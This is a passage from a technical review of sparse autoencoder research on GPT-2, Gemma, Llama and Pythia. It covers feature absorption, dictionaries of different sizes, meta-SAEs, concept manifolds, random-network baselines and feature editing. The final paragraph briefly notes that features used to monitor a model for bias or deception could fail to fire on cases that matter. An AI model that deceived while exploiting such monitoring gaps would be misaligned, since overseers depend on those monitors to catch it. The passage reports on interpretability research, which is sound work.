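Absorption concerns features within one dictionary, while Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared dictionaries of different sizes in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no feature can be split into simpler ones). They trained eight SAEs with 768 to 98,304 features on layer 8 of GPT-2, and also used two from Gemma Scope.

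Stitching inserts a feature from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If the reconstruction error falls, the feature adds information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already had that information, and the combined reconstruction includes it twice. In GPT-2, features whose closest match in the smaller SAE had a cosine similarity below 0.7 usually lowered the error, while features with closer matches usually raised it. For Gemma, the threshold was closer to 0.4.

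Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest GPT-2 SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. One of them responds to "make sure", and its cosine similarity with the nearest feature in the smaller SAE is only about 0.3. Adding all 657 to the smaller SAE lowered its error by almost 10%. The larger SAE's error is 18% lower than the smaller one's original error, so roughly half of its advantage comes from information that the smaller one misses.

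A feature in a larger dictionary that has counterparts in a smaller one can be a narrower version of one of them or a combination of several. Leask and colleagues illustrate how features combine with an example of three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can have six features, one for each colour and each shape, and use two of them to represent a blue square. A larger dictionary can have nine features, one for each pair of colour and shape, and represent the blue square with one.

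If all nine pairs are equally common and colour and shape are equally strong, the blue feature in the small dictionary holds a sixth of the squared energy. The large dictionary has three features for blue shapes and none for blue alone. Each of the three holds a ninth of the squared energy, and part of that belongs to the shape. A concept's rank can therefore change with the size of the dictionary, even when the model stays the same.

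When Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 SAEs of the same size, 94% of the features had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.7. These SAEs used a sparsity penalty, which tends to make separate runs learn similar features. Recurring across runs doesn't make a feature a basic unit, because a feature can recur in nearly every run at one dictionary size and be replaced by other features at another.

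### Taking features apart with a second SAE

The second method tests whether features are atomic. Leask and colleagues trained another SAE on the 49,152 feature directions of a GPT-2 SAE, treating those directions as activation vectors. This meta-SAE is a BatchTopK SAE with 2,304 features, and it represents each direction with four of them on average.

The direction for Albert Einstein splits into parts for science, famous people, space, German, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. The last part looks like the result of absorption, since an "Einstein" feature that has absorbed the first-letter direction would contain it. Other results are less tidy, such as the feature for the Android operating system, which splits into parts for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

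To test the decompositions, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a feature's parts and asked which of five features they belonged to. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 features, compared with 20% expected from guessing. The four wrong answers were random features, so a loose connection such as "something scientific" could often be enough to pick the right one.

The meta-SAE explains only 55% of the variance of the feature directions. If the average of the directions is close to zero, a typical direction and its reconstruction have a cosine of about 0.74, which barely meets the usual standard for a match. The unexplained part of the Einstein direction might be unique to Einstein. The experiment is good evidence that many features share simpler components, but it doesn't show that features consist only of those components. The components aren't canonical either, because a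 meta-SAE of another size could find different ones.

The meta-SAE's directions resemble the features that a small SAE learns from the model's activations. When Leask and colleagues replaced these directions with the nearest ones from an ordinary SAE of similar size, the meta-SAE's reconstructions became only slightly worse. The larger dictionary's features therefore seem to be partly combinations of what the smaller dictionary represents separately.

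### Concepts with more than one dimension

Splitting a feature into parts assumes that each part is a single direction. Some concepts vary continuously or in a cycle, and a language model may arrange their values along a curve or surface, called a manifold. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* reports that in Llama 3.1 8B, the activations for the days of the week form a loop, and those for colours form a curved surface. It also reports that moving an activation along such a curve, for instance from Wednesday towards Thursday, changes the model's predictions smoothly, so the model appears to use the shape.

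An SAE can represent a manifold in three ways. In capture, a small fixed group of features spans the whole manifold, and their coefficients give the position within it. In shattering, different features cover different parts of the manifold and rarely fire together. Dilution lies between the two, with many overlapping features and no small group that covers the whole manifold. In a test on artificial data with 48 known shapes, TopK SAEs shattered the shapes when $k$ was very small, captured them best near $k = 4$, and diluted them at larger values.

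The researchers then trained five kinds of SAE on Llama, including BatchTopK. For each concept, they added features one at a time and measured how well the group reconstructed the concept's shape. The scores levelled off only when the group had many more features than the shape has dimensions, which indicates dilution. For the days of the week, different features respond to different days. For years, some features respond to the last digit and others carry information about the decade. The year features may not be fragments of one concept, because they could also be read as two simple concepts that combine, as colour and shape do.

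Such a group can be hard to find, because its features may point in quite different directions. The paper looks instead at which features fire together. It sets $s_i$ to 1 if feature $i$ is active and to −1 if it isn't, and fits an Ising model, which physicists use for interacting magnets:

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big)$$

The terms $h_i$ account for how often each feature fires. A positive $J_{ij}$ means two features fire together more often than those rates and the other features explain, and a negative one means they fire together less often. Strong values of either sign can indicate that two features belong to the same concept. In a small test with three features for each of three concepts, this method separated the groups clearly, while the cosines between directions did not. On a BatchTopK SAE with $k = 64$, it recovered groups for temperature,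 colour and political bias, and found a new one for measurement uncertainty in scientific text.

The more features a concept is spread over, the smaller each feature's measured share tends to be. Suppose the seven days of the week are equally common and evenly spaced around a circle. Four features that point both ways along two perpendicular axes would each hold about a quarter of the concept's squared energy. Seven features, one for each day, would each hold a seventh. If a concept had 100 equally common values and one feature for each, every feature would hold 1%. A concept can therefore be dominant as a whole while all its features rank in the long tail.

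When several features represent one concept, adding up the squared lengths of their separate contributions doesn't necessarily give the concept's share of the reconstruction, because features with overlapping directions produce cross terms. It is safer to add the contributions together first and then take the squared length of the sum.

### Plausible descriptions from untrained models

Researchers usually take a feature to have a meaning if a description of it predicts where it fires. To test this criterion, Heap and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. They used a language model to describe 100 features from each SAE and then to judge whether marked tokens in new texts fitted the descriptions.

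The scores of the trained and random versions mostly overlapped for the largest model, but the trained version did better for the smallest. In a control, the researchers replaced each token's input vector with fresh random noise every time the token occurred, and the scores fell to near chance.

The control with random networks suggests that describable features can come from the input text. Even in a random network, a given word normally enters as the same vector each time. If the input is a sparse sum of directions, $x = Dz$, multiplying it by a random matrix $W$ gives $WDz$, which has the same coefficients $z$ but different directions, and an SAE can still find those directions. In the random models, separate features fire on "trainers", "papers" and "Fest". A description of such a feature can be accurate, but it describes the text rather than anything the model has learned.

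In the trained models, features in later layers fired on a wider range of tokens, while features in the random models mostly stayed limited to one or a few kinds of token. Only the trained models had features that both fired on many different tokens and had accurate descriptions.

The experiment therefore makes average description scores weaker evidence of learned computation. It doesn't show that SAEs find nothing more in trained models, and Heap and colleagues explicitly reject that conclusion. High scores can't rule out absorption either, because the inactive texts used in detection scoring are usually a random sample, which would seldom include the one word that an S feature skips.

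### Useful without being unique

Leask and colleagues still recommend using SAEs, but suggest trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. When they used single features to classify text on eight datasets, no size was consistently best. They give up the search for one correct list of features and judge a feature by whether it helps with a particular task.

First-letter features can help change a model's answer. Chanin and colleagues set the feature for a word's true first letter to zero and raised the feature for another letter to its usual level. With the best SAEs, at layers 7 to 9, this substantially shifted Gemma's predictions towards the new letter on average. But the method is unreliable for individual words, since some changed completely and others not at all.

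Korznikov and colleagues provide stronger evidence by restricting what SAEs could learn about layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. In one version, every feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. If two runs moved unrelated starting directions as far as allowed towards the same concept, the resulting features would typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, too low to count as a match.

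These SAEs were still almost as useful as ordinary ones. With BatchTopK, their average description score was 0.88, compared with 0.90 for full training. In an editing test, the researchers copied features from one city's name to another's, trying to make Gemma place Paris in Japan, for example, but still say that people there speak French. Fully trained BatchTopK SAEs scored about 0.72 to 0.74 at the higher numbers of active features, and the restricted ones reached 0.78 at best. SAEs whose directions couldn't change at all scored 0.57 to 0.62.

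This supports the claim that useful features need not be unique, but it weakens the case that a useful feature is also meaningful. If directions close to random work nearly as well, a successful edit is little evidence that training found the units the model itself uses. The editing test also involves learning which features to copy, so it measures what a selected group can do rather than what any one feature means. A dictionary with more than 70,000 features will also contain some that match a given label by chance.

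The cases a feature misses matter more for some uses than for others. If someone is collecting examples of words that begin with S, it matters little that the feature misses "short." Chanin and colleagues are more concerned about using features to monitor a model for bias or deception, because a feature could fail to fire on a case that someone needs to catch.
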